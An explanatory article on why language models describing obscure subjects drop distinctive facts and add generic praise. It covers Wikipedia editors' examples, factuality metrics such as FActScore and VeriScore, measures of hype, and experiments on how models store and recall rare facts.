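# Why language models replace rare facts with generic praise when they describe obscure subjects

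## What happens when a language model describes an obscure subject?

A large language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. When asked to describe a little-known person, place or thing, it often leaves out the unusual facts and supplies flattering statements that would fit hundreds of other subjects. Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing, by the volunteer editors of WikiProject AI Cleanup, gives an example in which the "inventor of the first train-coupling device" becomes "a revolutionary titan of industry". The subject becomes, in the editors' words, "simultaneously less specific and more exaggerated".

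The train-coupling example is hypothetical, but the editors also quote passages from real Wikipedia articles and drafts. One, added in June 2023, describes Douéra, a suburb of Algiers. It gives a census figure for the population, then praises the town's "coastal charm" and its significance as "a dynamic hub of activity and culture". Douéra is inland, on high ground above the Mitidja plain. It began in 1830 as a military camp and hospital on the road from Algiers to Blida. Very few towns share that history, and the quoted passage leaves it out.

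The Spanish changed the name of Bakunutan, a town in the northern Philippines, to Bacnotan. Text added to the article on the town in December 2024 presents this as proof of the townspeople's long resistance and of "the transformative power of unity". A change of spelling does not seem to prove either, and the name may come from a word meaning "to flog".

A July 2025 draft about the Goebel Goe II, a German aircraft engine of the First World War, was a little better. It states that the engine "saw only limited application", but adds that it "contributes to the broader history of early aviation engineering", which is true of every aircraft engine of the period. A more distinctive fact is that the engine powered the Alter A.1, a fighter plane of which the manufacturer built only one.

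### Lost facts and added praise

A specific is a statement true of the subject and few others, such as a date, a name or an invention. Generic praise is a favourable statement that would fit many subjects of the same kind. In the train-coupling example, the description loses a specific and gains generic praise, but these two changes don't always occur together.

A language model can add praise without dropping specific facts. The Douéra passage kept its census figure, which may or may not be right. Another of the editors' examples, about the Indian railway station Darbhanga Junction, claims that the station "holds a pivotal place" in its railway zone, but readers still learn that it has 8 tracks, 6 platforms and a track gauge of 1,676 mm.

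Text can also lack specific facts without being flattering. A June 2025 addition on the Haolai River in China describes the river as "of interest to researchers and conservationists" and mentions ongoing efforts to monitor its health. It contains no researcher's name, no date and hardly any praise. The same goes for a July 2024 passage on *Lethrinops lethrinus*, a fish of Lake Malawi, which mentions that overfishing, pollution and habitat destruction could harm the species, as they could almost any freshwater fish.

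Researchers need to measure missing facts and flattery separately, because counting flattering adjectives doesn't show how many facts are missing, or vice versa. The two may also have different causes.

### What a model can do when it lacks a fact

Suppose a user asks for the birthplace of a minor Hungarian footballer and the model has no usable record of it. The model may answer "Budapest", which will sometimes be correct. Someone checking the answer can't tell a lucky guess from knowledge, so these guesses inflate estimates of what models know.

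More often the guess is wrong, and the model has invented a fact. The editors' clearest cases involve references. In a passage about Ohm's law, ChatGPT cited two nonexistent articles from the *Proceedings of the IEEE*, an engineering journal, with volume numbers, page numbers and digital identifiers. One was dated 1967, more than thirty years after its supposed author died. Ohm's law is well known, but the literature on its limits is obscure, and the model made up plausible references to fill the gap.

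The model can also generate a statement that it lacks information. One such statement, which ended up in Wikipedia, was that the model had no specific information about the current status of the Chester Mental Health Center as of its "last knowledge update in January 2022". These statements are useless in an encyclopedia, but they can help a reader decide whether to look elsewhere.

The remaining option is a general statement, as with the Haolai River. Its great advantage for anyone trying to avoid errors is that it is almost impossible to refute. A fact-checker can look up an invented date, but not whether a river is of interest to researchers.

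These responses often appear together. A March 2025 passage on Studniční hora, a Czech mountain, begins with a disclaimer that the search results contain limited information about its animals, then describes what the mountain "likely supports". The editors note that the claim that something is undocumented may itself be a guess. When the missing information concerns someone's private life, the model may write that the person "maintains a low profile", which presents a gap in the model's information as a fact about the person.

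### From training to finished text

Facts can go missing at several points between a model's training and its finished answer. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run a very large body of text through the model and adjust it until it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well. Most of what the model can later state from memory comes from this stage, and the coverage is very uneven. Researchers call a person, place or thing that rarely appears in the training text a long-tail entity. Outsiders can seldom count these appearances, so they commonly use page views as a stand-in.

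A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with five more questions. Developers correct this in later stages of training, called post-training. They fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, receives scores and shifts toward the kind of answer that scored well. Because people cannot score millions of answers, developers collect a smaller number of human judgments, typically choices between two answers to the same question, and train a second model to predict those choices. This second model is called a preference model, or a reward model when its scores are used to train another model. If the human judges prefer smooth, general prose, the preference model can learn to score such prose higher, and the language model can then learn to write it.

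A language model writes a description one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a separate procedure, called decoding, picks one. In an invented example, after the words "The engineer became famous for his", the model might give "contributions" a probability of 60% and "coupling", the engineer's actual invention, 10%, with the rest spread over other words. A procedure that always takes the most likely token will write "contributions" every time, and the sentence will probably end up generic. A procedure that draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities will write "coupling" about one time in ten. Sharpening is any change that shifts probability from unlikely outputs to likely ones. If it raises "contributions" to 80% and lowers "coupling" to 2%, the second procedure will write "coupling" only about one time in fifty, even though the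 model still has the information about the invention.

The reason a fact is missing also depends on whether the prompt contains a source text, such as a pasted document or web search results. In closed-book writing there is no source text, so the model works from memory alone and may never have learned the fact. In open-book writing the prompt includes a source text, and if the source contained the fact, the model left out information it had been given.

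### Regression to the mean, as a hypothesis

The editors of WikiProject AI Cleanup attribute the generic praise to what they call regression to the mean. They write that models drift toward the statistically most likely result that applies to the widest variety of cases. Specific, unusual facts are rare in the training text, while positive, important-sounding language is common because the internet generally describes famous people that way. Models therefore replace the rare facts with the common language.

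This is a plausible hypothesis, but as it stands it runs two kinds of rarity together. Any mention of a particular train-coupling device is rare in the training text as a whole. It need not be rare in text about its inventor. Suppose forty web pages mention the man and thirty-five of them mention the device. Then

P(device | his name) = 35/40, or about 88%,

even though those thirty-five pages are a vanishing share of everything the model has read. A model that had learned this relationship perfectly would mention the device nearly every time someone asked about him. Rarity in the whole body of text is therefore not enough to explain the loss.

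The hypothesis could still hold, because forty pages may be too few for the model to learn the connection. It would then fall back on what it has learned about inventors or industrialists in general. Statisticians call a closely related effect shrinkage, in which a sensible estimate from scant data is pulled toward the group average. In a simple version, with n observations of the subject, the estimate gives a weight of n/(n + k) to the subject's own record and k/(n + k) to the group average, where k sets the strength of the pull. If k is 100, the subject's own record gets a weight of about 29% with forty observations and 99% with ten thousand. Language models don't explicitly calculate anything like this, and the numbers are only for illustration. But if the analogy holds, facts should disappear more often as subjects get rarer, which researchers can test by comparing popular subjects with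 obscure ones.

The explanation has a second gap. A model that drew words strictly in proportion to their probabilities would still produce unlikely ones, at roughly the rate it had learned for them. For the model to drift steadily toward common phrases, something has to make likely words even more likely, and pretraining alone is not an obvious candidate.

The editors' single explanation combines three proposed causes, one for each stage. First, a fact's rarity in the training data may affect encoding (whether the model stored the fact at all) or recall (whether the model can produce a stored fact when asked). Second, the decoding procedure, which samples the words, may not select a fact that the model could have produced. Third, training on preferences may have taught the model to produce polished generalities because they earn higher scores. All three could operate at once, but they need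 different fixes. Better coverage in the training data, for example, would do little about a reward model that favors generalities. None of the three alone explains why the replacement is flattering rather than just vague.

### What kind of evidence the guide is

FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025) quotes an earlier version of the editors' introduction, which describes the list as a catalogue of very common patterns from "many thousands of instances" of AI-generated text. The list is therefore a good source of hypotheses but poorly suited to testing them. The editors call it descriptive and label it an advice page that the wider Wikipedia community has not reviewed.

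The main problem is how the passages are selected. Editors usually only suspect that a model wrote a passage, partly because it shows the signs on the list. They would not suspect a model's description that kept its facts and stayed neutral, so it would never be collected. The collection therefore cannot show how common the pattern is. Editors' suspicions are also sometimes wrong. A 2025 preprint that they cite found that heavy users of language models correctly identify AI-written articles about 90% of the time, while people who rarely use the models do only slightly better than chance.

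There is also no control group of human writing, and human writers can call a town a vibrant hub too. *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide*, the Wikipedia project's manual for volunteers, warns that a search for the listed signs turns up text from before the era of chatbots "startlingly often". Ilyas Lebleu, a founder of the project, says in 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes* that after editors noticed the unnatural prose, they managed to produce similar styles with ChatGPT. This informal check shows that the model can write that way, but not how often it does or whether a hurried human would do better with the same subject.

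The evidence for lost facts is even thinner. A quotation can show that a draft added praise, but not that the draft left a fact out. The guide quotes only one sentence from the Goebel Goe II draft, and the rest may have mentioned the Alter A.1. The editors usually don't have the prompt either, so a reader can't tell whether the model was writing from memory, or whether the user supplied a good source or asked for promotional text. The Douéra, Bacnotan and Goebel passages also date from 2023 to 2025, and the editors report that newer models praise their subjects more subtly.

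The problem was serious enough that Wikipedia's volunteer editors banned using language models to generate or rewrite articles, with some exceptions. They adopted the policy on March 20, 2026, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*.

At least one study of AI text on Wikipedia has a comparison group. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff ran two automatic detectors over newly created pages and over pages from before the release of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. They set the detectors to wrongly flag about 1% of human-written pages, and the detectors flagged about 5% of the new English articles. This measures how much AI text there is, but not whether models lose more facts than people do. To test that, a researcher would need descriptions of the same obscure subjects by both models and people, and an independent list of the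 facts available about each subject.

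## How can lost facts and added praise be measured?

Researchers usually score a long answer for accuracy by breaking it into small claims and checking each one. This method catches invented facts, but it can rank an empty description above an informative one. To measure lost facts and added praise, researchers also need to count at least the distinctive facts and the promotional words in the text.

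### Checking a text claim by claim

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had three AI systems write short biographies of 183 people. A language model split each biography into atomic claims, short statements with one piece of information each, and human annotators corrected the split. Other annotators then checked each claim against English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant.

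One sentence about the performer Ylona Garcia named three television programmes and yielded eight claims. Wikipedia supported her appearance on one programme, *ASAP*, but not on the other two. It also supported the claim that she "has appeared in various TV shows". This claim counted as much as the one about *ASAP*, although it is true of nearly everyone in television.

If a text y contains N(y) atomic claims and the evidence supports S(y) of them, then

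factual precision: P(y) = S(y) / N(y)

detail level: S(y)

A system's FActScore is its average precision over the biographies it didn't refuse to write. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues built an automatic version, in which a language model labels each claim true or false using retrieved Wikipedia passages.

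FActScore also grouped people by rarity, using either their mentions in Wikipedia or the views of their Wikipedia page, whichever was larger. People were very rare if that number was below 100, rare from 100 to 1,000, and very frequent above 100,000, with two more bands in between. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% to 16% as the people became rarer. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, but the design is still useful. However, it measures only errors, so a biography could lose every distinctive fact and still score 100%.

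Many texts also contain opinions or advice, which no search can settle. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, therefore told their model to extract only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state. Their program uses each claim as a Google query, and a second model decides whether the results support it. To discourage very short answers, they combine precision with a second term:

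R(y) = min(S(y) / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × P(y) × R(y) / (P(y) + R(y))

K is the median number of claims in all the tested models' answers to that type of prompt. For biographies, it was 26. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses *VERISCORE*'s method as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the checker.

### Why missing facts are hard to count

Neither score counts the facts that a text leaves out. That would require a list of facts that the text ought to contain:

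recall = reference facts stated in the text / all reference facts

For most people, no such list exists. A famous person has thousands of recorded facts, so even a good 100-word biography omits nearly all of them. For an obscure person, the only list may be a three-sentence encyclopedia article. In both cases, someone has to decide which omissions matter.

Min and colleagues left recall to future work, but they gave an example of missing information. A highly accurate biography of Mary I of England described her exclusion from the line of succession but never explained how she got back into it and became queen.

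The R term in VeriScore is only a rough measure of recall. K is the number of claims in a typical model's answer, so any K supported claims give the maximum R, however trivial they are. If every model became vaguer, K would fall too, and the scores might hardly change.

An easy improvement is to report the level of detail alongside precision. Min and colleagues recommend something similar, which is to report the average number of claims and the share of refusals. In their data, two small models, Alpaca and Vicuna, had nearly the same precision, about 40%, but Alpaca's biographies contained about 17 claims each and Vicuna's about 46. That works out to roughly 7 supported claims per biography for Alpaca and 18 for Vicuna.

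The extreme case is a text with no claims, such as a refusal. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) tested ways to guarantee a chosen level of accuracy, and they counted every refusal as factual. As they raised the accuracy target on biographies, an AI judge rated the answers less complete. A model trained on a score that counts refusals as factual could presumably also learn to give up completeness for accuracy.

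### True claims that tell the reader nothing

Min and colleagues assume that every claim has equal weight, so "He was an engineer" counts as much as the name of his invention. A writer can produce almost unlimited claims like the first. *Core* (2024) raises the suspicion that a model could reach high precision by stating facts that are obvious for the type of subject.

How a program splits sentences can make this worse. Song and colleagues found that SAFE, an earlier scoring method, broke a description of a museum into four overlapping claims. The first was "Longwood House is a place", and the last was that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world.

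Weighting claims by importance would help. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) does this because the many correct minor claims in a long answer hide an error in the key information. Importance isn't quite the same as rarity, but in a description of an inventor, the invention is usually both important and rare.

An extractor that follows the VeriScore rules should skip opinions, so a paragraph of compliments would leave precision unchanged, but in practice some compliments are extracted as claims. One extracted claim was that Germany "is maintaining its competitive edge in a rapidly changing global landscape", and the search results didn't support it. In the FActScore data, a statement that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to various charities counted as an error because his Wikipedia page didn't mention any donations. A low score can therefore come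 from invented facts or unsupported compliments, and the score alone doesn't show which.

For obscure subjects, "not supported" often just means that the checker found nothing. When Song and colleagues had people verify 320 claims against search results, the evidence supported 55%, contradicted under 3%, and was inconclusive for the rest. Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 unsupported claims about obscure people and found that 3 were true. One concerned a memoir by Hibo Wardere that appeared in Google Books but not in Wikipedia. Thirty claims is a small sample, but the error matters because unusual claims are the most likely to go unconfirmed.

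Obscure people also share names with others. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that mixed up two men called Dick Hanley, one from American football and the other a swimmer. The paragraph scored 100% because each claim was true of one of them.

### Precision in longer texts

Length also affects these scores. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of the same 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words. They checked claims against Wikipedia first and then Google. This method's verdicts matched those of human fact-checkers on 89% of claims, compared with 70% for FActScore. Precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For 140 subjects that weren't people, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

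One possible reason is that early errors cause later ones. But when Zhao and colleagues put a false fact into the opening sentence and let the model continue, the rest of the biography was about as accurate as before. Another possible reason is that models lose accuracy after writing a lot of text, but a 200-word section on someone's career was equally accurate whether the section before it was short or long.

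Their preferred explanation is that the model runs out of facts it knows well. GPT-4o had a precision of 86.0% when asked for 400 words on a person's early life and, separately, 400 on the person's career. Its precision was 88.3% when it wrote 200 words on each in a single answer. The difference is small, but the single answer was more precise for every pair of topics they tried.

In one of the study's examples, the extra text includes both errors and praise. At 100 words, GPT-4o already called Nisar Ahmad Kakru "a distinguished Indian jurist". At 200 words, it added a wrong year for his appointment as chief justice and said he had earned "respect among his peers and the legal community". This fits the idea that models add praise when they run short of facts, but it is a single example, and the study didn't count praise. Its main figures also average over well-known and obscure people.

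The longer biography can be more informative despite its lower precision. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, the 500-word version contains about 4.8 times as many supported claims as the 100-word version. Comparing models on precision therefore requires a fixed length, because otherwise a model that stops early will look better than it is.

### Measuring empty and promotional wording

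Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct measure of vague wording in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*. They asked 19 experts in writing, linguistics, computing and philosophy to define "slop", a popular word for low-quality AI text, and sorted the answers into seven categories. One category, density, covers wordy text with little information, including "generic statements that could apply in almost any context". Wikipedia's editors have a similar complaint, but they also object to flattery.

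Three professional copy-editors then marked passages in news articles and in answers to search queries. They applied the density label to about half the texts, and their agreement was modest. Kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree, was 0.17. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.55. Shaib and colleagues trust the second figure more because their editors used the labels at different rates. Because the two figures differ so much, one editor's opinion is weak evidence, and a study of biographies would need several readers per text.

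GPT-5 was a poor replacement for the editors. When Shaib and colleagues asked it to mark low-density passages in the news articles, the editors had also marked only 26% of the text it chose, and it found only 8% of the text they had marked. Newer models may do better.

The density label also makes no distinction between flattering and neutral padding. The flat remarks about the Haolai River would get it as readily as a paragraph of compliments. Praise needs its own measure, and the best rules available come from medical research. Batalo, Shimomoto and Millar (2025), in *Hype or not?*, wrote a procedure for deciding whether an adjective in a grant application is promotional. An annotator takes the adjective in its sentence and works through these questions:

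1. Does it express a positive value judgement? If not, as in "the first step", it isn't hype.
2. Is it hyperbolic? "Revolutionary" and "groundbreaking" count as hype almost automatically.
3. Is it gratuitous? In "we developed innovative technologies", deleting "innovative" leaves the content unchanged, so it is hype. If the deletion would change the content, or the sentence gives a reason for the word, it isn't.
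4. Does a modifier strengthen it, as in "truly novel"?
5. Does it stand next to another promotional word, as in "innovative and creative leader"?
6. If it is still unclear, is the rest of the sentence promotional?

These rules work well on the train-coupling example from Wikipedia's guide. "Revolutionary" in "a revolutionary titan of industry" fails the second question. "First" in "inventor of the first train-coupling device" is also favourable, but it stays because deleting it would change the claim. The rules don't cover "titan" because they apply only to adjectives.

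Three researchers applied the procedure to 550 sentences containing 11 adjectives about novelty. Their pairwise kappas were 0.60 to 0.78 before they discussed their disagreements and 0.94 to 0.98 afterwards. The earlier figures better indicate how well independent raters would agree. The researchers dropped 13 unresolved cases and judged 392 of the remaining 537 uses to be hype. A small language model that they fine-tuned on these labels classified 86% of the test sentences correctly, a modest improvement on the 73% it would have scored by always answering "hype".

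A word labeled as hype can still be accurate. Batalo and colleagues point out that penicillin really was revolutionary. The procedure also covers only one kind of praise, in biomedical English, and it would need adapting and retesting for biographies.

Counting rare words is an unreliable way to measure lost facts, because a fairly rare word like "multifaceted" can describe almost anyone. In *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) had a Llama model rewrite human documents while keeping their meaning. The rewrites generally scored higher on a standard measure of word rarity, although they used a narrower range of uncommon words. Since the meaning was supposed to stay the same, the higher scores are unlikely to reflect additional facts.

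### Two biographies of the same engineer

Suppose two models each write exactly 100 words about Tobias Hennock, an invented railway engineer. Biography A is specific:

> Tobias Hennock (1841–1903) was an English railway engineer. Born in Darlington, the son of a blacksmith, he joined the Stockton works at fourteen. In 1872 he patented a coupling that let workers join wagons from beside the track, without stepping between them. The North Eastern Railway tested it at Shildon on forty coal wagons but rejected it because the hook froze in winter. Hennock sold the patent to a Belgian firm in 1879 and used the money to open a foundry in Middlesbrough, which made pump valves until 1911. He also wrote a short manual on brake maintenance.

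Biography B is generic:

> Tobias Hennock was a pioneering English engineer of the Victorian era whose remarkable career spanned a period of rapid industrial change. Working on the railways, he made significant contributions to engineering and showed both exceptional dedication and great ingenuity. Railways were transforming Britain at the time, and engineers played a vital role in making them safer for the public. Hennock's innovative approach to practical problems reflected the spirit of his age. He died in 1903, leaving behind an enduring legacy. Today his inspiring story reminds readers of the talented engineers whose hard work helped build the modern world of transport.

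Biography A contains 20 verifiable claims. Two are wrong: Hennock came from Durham, and the firm that bought the patent was French. Biography B contains eight, all true, but two are about railways in general, and most of the others would be true of thousands of people.

A supported claim counts as specific if it would probably become false when Hennock's name is replaced with that of another railway engineer of the period. By this test the frozen hook is specific, while "English" and "railway engineer" are not. The table counts adjectives as promotional if they would probably fall under the hype rules.

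| Measure | Biography A | Biography B |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable claims | 20 | 8 |
| Factual precision | 90% | 100% |
| Detail level | 18 | 8 |
| Supported claims specific to Hennock | 16 | 1 |
| Promotional adjectives per 100 words | 0 | 10 |

Biography B scores higher on precision, but Biography A does better on every other comparison in the table. Biography A tells the reader what Hennock made and why it failed, but it also contains two mistakes. Whether the extra facts are worth the mistakes depends on the use. A wrong birthplace matters little to a casual reader, but the wrong nationality for the buyer could matter a lot to someone tracing the patent.

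VeriScore's combined formula ranks this pair correctly. With K set to 14, the median of the two claim counts, Biography A scores 0.95 and Biography B scores 0.73. But if B's writer replaced some of the praise with six more true claims about Victorian railways, B would score 1.00 without any more information about Hennock.

Precision also depends on the checker's sources. Suppose the only source is a short article that confirms everything in B but only ten of A's eighteen true claims. A's precision drops to 50%, while B's stays at 100%. The specific text scores lower because so little has been recorded about its subject.

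### What a full test would need

A test of the whole pattern would start with subjects in several popularity bands, and its results would depend partly on how popularity is measured. *TailNLG* (2026) counts the claims about each subject in Wikidata, a public database of facts. It classes subjects as long-tail if they fall outside the top 20%, which account for 80% of all claims. This count is easy to compute, but it mixes up how well known a subject is with how many facts are available to score. A model that states three recorded facts has a recall of 20% for a subject with 15 claims and 5% for one with 60. Page views or counts of mentions in text partly avoid this problem.

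The researchers would then choose perhaps 15 reference facts per subject, matching the kinds of facts across bands and including a few unusual ones. The facts should come from archives, newspapers or specialist books as well as Wikipedia, so that a true but obscure statement doesn't count as an invention. Each model would respond to a neutral prompt by writing 100 words about each subject from memory, and human writers would describe the same subjects for comparison.

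Annotators would score each text without knowing its author or its subject's popularity band. To measure lost facts, they would count the reference facts the text included and record any errors or refusal. To measure added praise, they would count promotional words and mark sentences that would fit other subjects.

If models replace rare facts with praise, recall should fall and praise should rise as subjects become more obscure. If recall falls while praise stays level, the models probably praise all subjects about equally, and the praise is only more noticeable when there are fewer facts around it. A stronger test would check whether, among similarly obscure subjects, the descriptions that lost the most facts also gained the most praise.

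A literature search found no study that measures both lost facts and added praise across levels of popularity. The closest was *Beyond Questions* (2026). One of its experiments measured precision and recall for GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 subjects in each of three popularity bands: fewer than 20 Wikidata statements, 20 to 49, and 50 or more. The effect of popularity differed between models. Across the three bands, Llama 4 Scout's precision stayed between 51% and 54%. Its recall stayed between 6% and 8%, so low even for the best-known subjects that it had little room to fall further.

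## Does rarity in the training data explain the missing facts?

The simplest explanation for a missing fact is that the model rarely or never saw it in training. Two papers from 2023 made this the standard view. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al.) related accuracy to how often information appears in the training text, while *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al.) related it to the subject's popularity. Both found that models answer questions about common things more accurately than questions about rare ones, and researchers mostly concluded that the models had never stored the rare facts.

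The finding alone doesn't establish that conclusion. A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model lacks a fact or has it and can't produce it. Rare facts may also differ from common ones in other ways, such as how clearly the sources state them. Later experiments address both problems, some by controlling how often each fact appears in the training data.

### How many times a model needs to see a fact

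Researchers can control how often a model sees a fact by training it on biographies of fictional people. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) generated short biographies, giving each person a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. James Frida Zhu, for example, comes from Shanghai and has a degree in statistics. The researchers trained a small model on these biographies and tracked how well it predicted each attribute in new sentences about that person.

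The model learned in three stages. It very quickly learned how common each value was overall, such as the share of people born in Shanghai. Its performance then stalled at the best level possible from those shares alone. It began to connect particular names with particular birthplaces and employers only after the stall.

The stall's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people the model had to learn about. During the stall, the model was developing the attention patterns that carry information from a person's name to the place in the sentence where the attribute belongs. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of a fully trained one, the stall disappeared.

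Making some people appear much more often than others also shortened the stall, probably because learning to recall facts about the famous people helped the model learn to recall facts about everyone else. But the last stage then took longer, since the model still had to learn about the people who rarely appeared.

In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) divided fictional people into nine equal groups, whose biographies appeared in the training text 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times. After training, they gave the model the start of a sentence about a person and checked whether it continued with the right attribute. In one version of the experiment, the training text contained only biographies. In the other, biographies of 20,000 people were scattered through ordinary web pages and made up about 7% of the text.

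In the web version, the models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer in the training data. Recall rose from 20% at roughly 10 exposures to 80% at roughly 100. The inventor in the earlier example, whose train-coupling device appears on thirty-five web pages, would fall in the middle of that range. But these models had fewer than 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns), and larger models generally need fewer exposures. The thresholds therefore don't apply to commercial chatbots, although their recall probably also rises gradually with exposure.

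Lu and Zhang were mainly interested in making training cheaper by doing most of the arithmetic with 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. The 4-bit models needed 32% more exposures to reach the same recall in the biography-only version and 52% more in the web version. Some of the increase came from testing the models at 4 bits as well. Testing them with 16-bit arithmetic reduced the increases to 26% and 30%.

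The change barely showed in the loss, the usual measure of training progress, which differed by only about 0.5% and 2%. The loss is the average penalty for giving a low probability to the text that actually comes next, and frequent facts dominate that average. In the biography-only version, people seen eight times or fewer were 44% of the population but supplied only 3% of the attribute values. A developer who compares training methods by their loss could easily choose one that learns fewer rare facts.

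### Facts the model has but can't produce

Outsiders can't inspect the training data or internal parameters of large commercial models to check whether the models store rare facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) therefore tested for stored facts by giving models very strong hints. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each with ten questions.

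One of their examples is that the rock band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test encoding, they give the model the text of a Wikipedia article up to the answer, typically about 100 words, and let it finish the sentence. A second version ends with a question. They don't let the model think before answering, because it might then work out a fact it hasn't stored.

To test recall, they remove the article and ask four questions. Two go from the band to the club, in different wordings, and two go from the club to the band. The model answers every question eight times, and another model grades the answers. The score for a question q is

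g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

A fact counts as encoded if g(q) is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding tasks. It counts as known only if g(q) is above 0.5 on all four recall questions. The remaining four questions are multiple-choice.

Gemini-2.5-Pro built the benchmark from a sample of 10,000 Wikipedia pages. It looked for facts that a reader couldn't guess from the preceding text, and it dropped a fact if any of its questions was ambiguous. Calderon and colleagues then tested 13 models with and without thinking (intermediate text that a model generates before its answer) and collected about 4.5 million answers.

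The strongest models in the test, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. When they answered without thinking, they still failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Smaller models more often lacked the fact. The smallest version of Google's Gemma3, with 1 billion parameters, failed to encode 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion version failed to encode 23%.

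The comparison between popular and obscure pages is the most relevant part. These are Gemini-3-Pro's results for facts from the least-viewed fifth of the pages and the most-viewed fifth:

| Gemini-3-Pro | Least-viewed pages | Most-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled without thinking | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Encoded facts recalled with thinking | 83.4% | 95.9% |

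Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all facts that the model could directly recall, which was about 60% for the obscure pages and 84% for the popular ones. If the model had encoded the obscure facts as often as the popular ones, the 60% would have risen only to 63%. So nearly all of the gap comes from recall, which means rarity matters mostly because it makes stored facts harder to retrieve.

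Thinking helps most where recall is weakest. It added 20.1 percentage points for the obscure pages and 11.3 for the popular ones. Calderon and colleagues think that the extra text mainly helps the model find what it has stored. In models designed for thinking, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly recalled, and only 5–20% of those that weren't encoded. More varied answers don't seem to explain the gain, because the models became more consistent when they used thinking. They might also deduce the answer from other facts, although none of these questions needs a chain of deductions.

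It's unclear how these percentages apply to written descriptions. A WikiProfile question asks for a particular fact, while a request to describe Oasis contains no hint that the band's first venue is worth mentioning, which should make recall worse. But a description of Oasis never requires the model to get from the club to the band, which was the harder direction for nearly every model. GPT-5 recalled 83% of its encoded facts on questions of the band-to-club kind and 74% on the reverse. The benchmark shows that many rare facts are stored, but it includes no descriptions, so it doesn't measure how many would appear in a biography.

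### Subjects without a Wikipedia page

Even the least-viewed subjects in WikiProfile have a Wikipedia page. Developers value Wikipedia as training text, and other websites copy it, so a model may see a fact about one of these subjects many times. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their facts are relatively prominent. The 94.5% figure is therefore weak evidence about an engineer who appears only in two local newspaper articles and a museum's newsletter.

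Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, seem to have tested more obscure material. They searched web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training data, found pairs that disagreed about a fact, and wrote 1,094 questions about the disagreements. The three strongest of the 32 models they tested gave no verified answer, or included a wrong one, on only 2–3% of the questions.

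But a poor web page can be about a famous person. One sample question is about Mother Teresa's date of birth, which different pages give as August 26 or 27, 1910. Pan and colleagues also kept a question only if sources such as Wikipedia confirmed both answers. Their results therefore don't show that models have encoded facts about obscure people.

They do show that frequency matters within a single subject. The best model gave both versions of a fact on 52.4% of the questions, and in nearly all the other cases it gave only one. The more web pages supported the less common version, the more likely models were to include it. So even when a subject is famous, a model can leave out an unusual detail and give a better-known one instead.

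The model may well have nothing to recall about someone with no Wikipedia page and only a few mentions anywhere. Lu and Zhang's results suggest this, but their models were tiny by commercial standards. Researchers would need to test large models on real, verifiably obscure subjects to find out how often the models have encoded anything about them.

### What a model should write when it doesn't know

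Either way, the right fact is missing, and Wikipedia's editors propose their regression-to-the-mean hypothesis to explain what replaces it. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) make a similar argument in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on rare facts. They claim that a model can often get a lower loss by predicting a common, generic continuation than by predicting the true but rare name. They give the example of a model predicting that someone born in 18th-century France was a peasant, but they don't test the claim.

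There is something to it. If a model knows nothing about a person except the country and century, "peasant" is a sensible guess, and it should get a high probability. But this doesn't mean that the model should write "peasant" every time. The average loss is

loss = −Σ p(x) ln q(x)

where p(x) is the share of cases in which the training text continues with x, and q(x) is the model's probability for x. This sum is lowest when q equals p, so a model does best by matching the actual shares.

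Suppose that in biographies of little-known engineers, the earlier example "became famous for his" is followed by a general word 60% of the time and a particular invention 40% of the time. If the model gives these two outcomes probabilities of 60% and 40%, its average loss is 0.67. If it gives them 99% and 1%, its average loss is 1.85. Pretraining therefore penalizes a model that exaggerates the common option.

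A model trained this way, and sampled without changing its probabilities, would name an invention 40% of the time even for an engineer it knew nothing about. The invention would nearly always be wrong. It might be a brake or a signal lamp, since railway engineers invent things like that.

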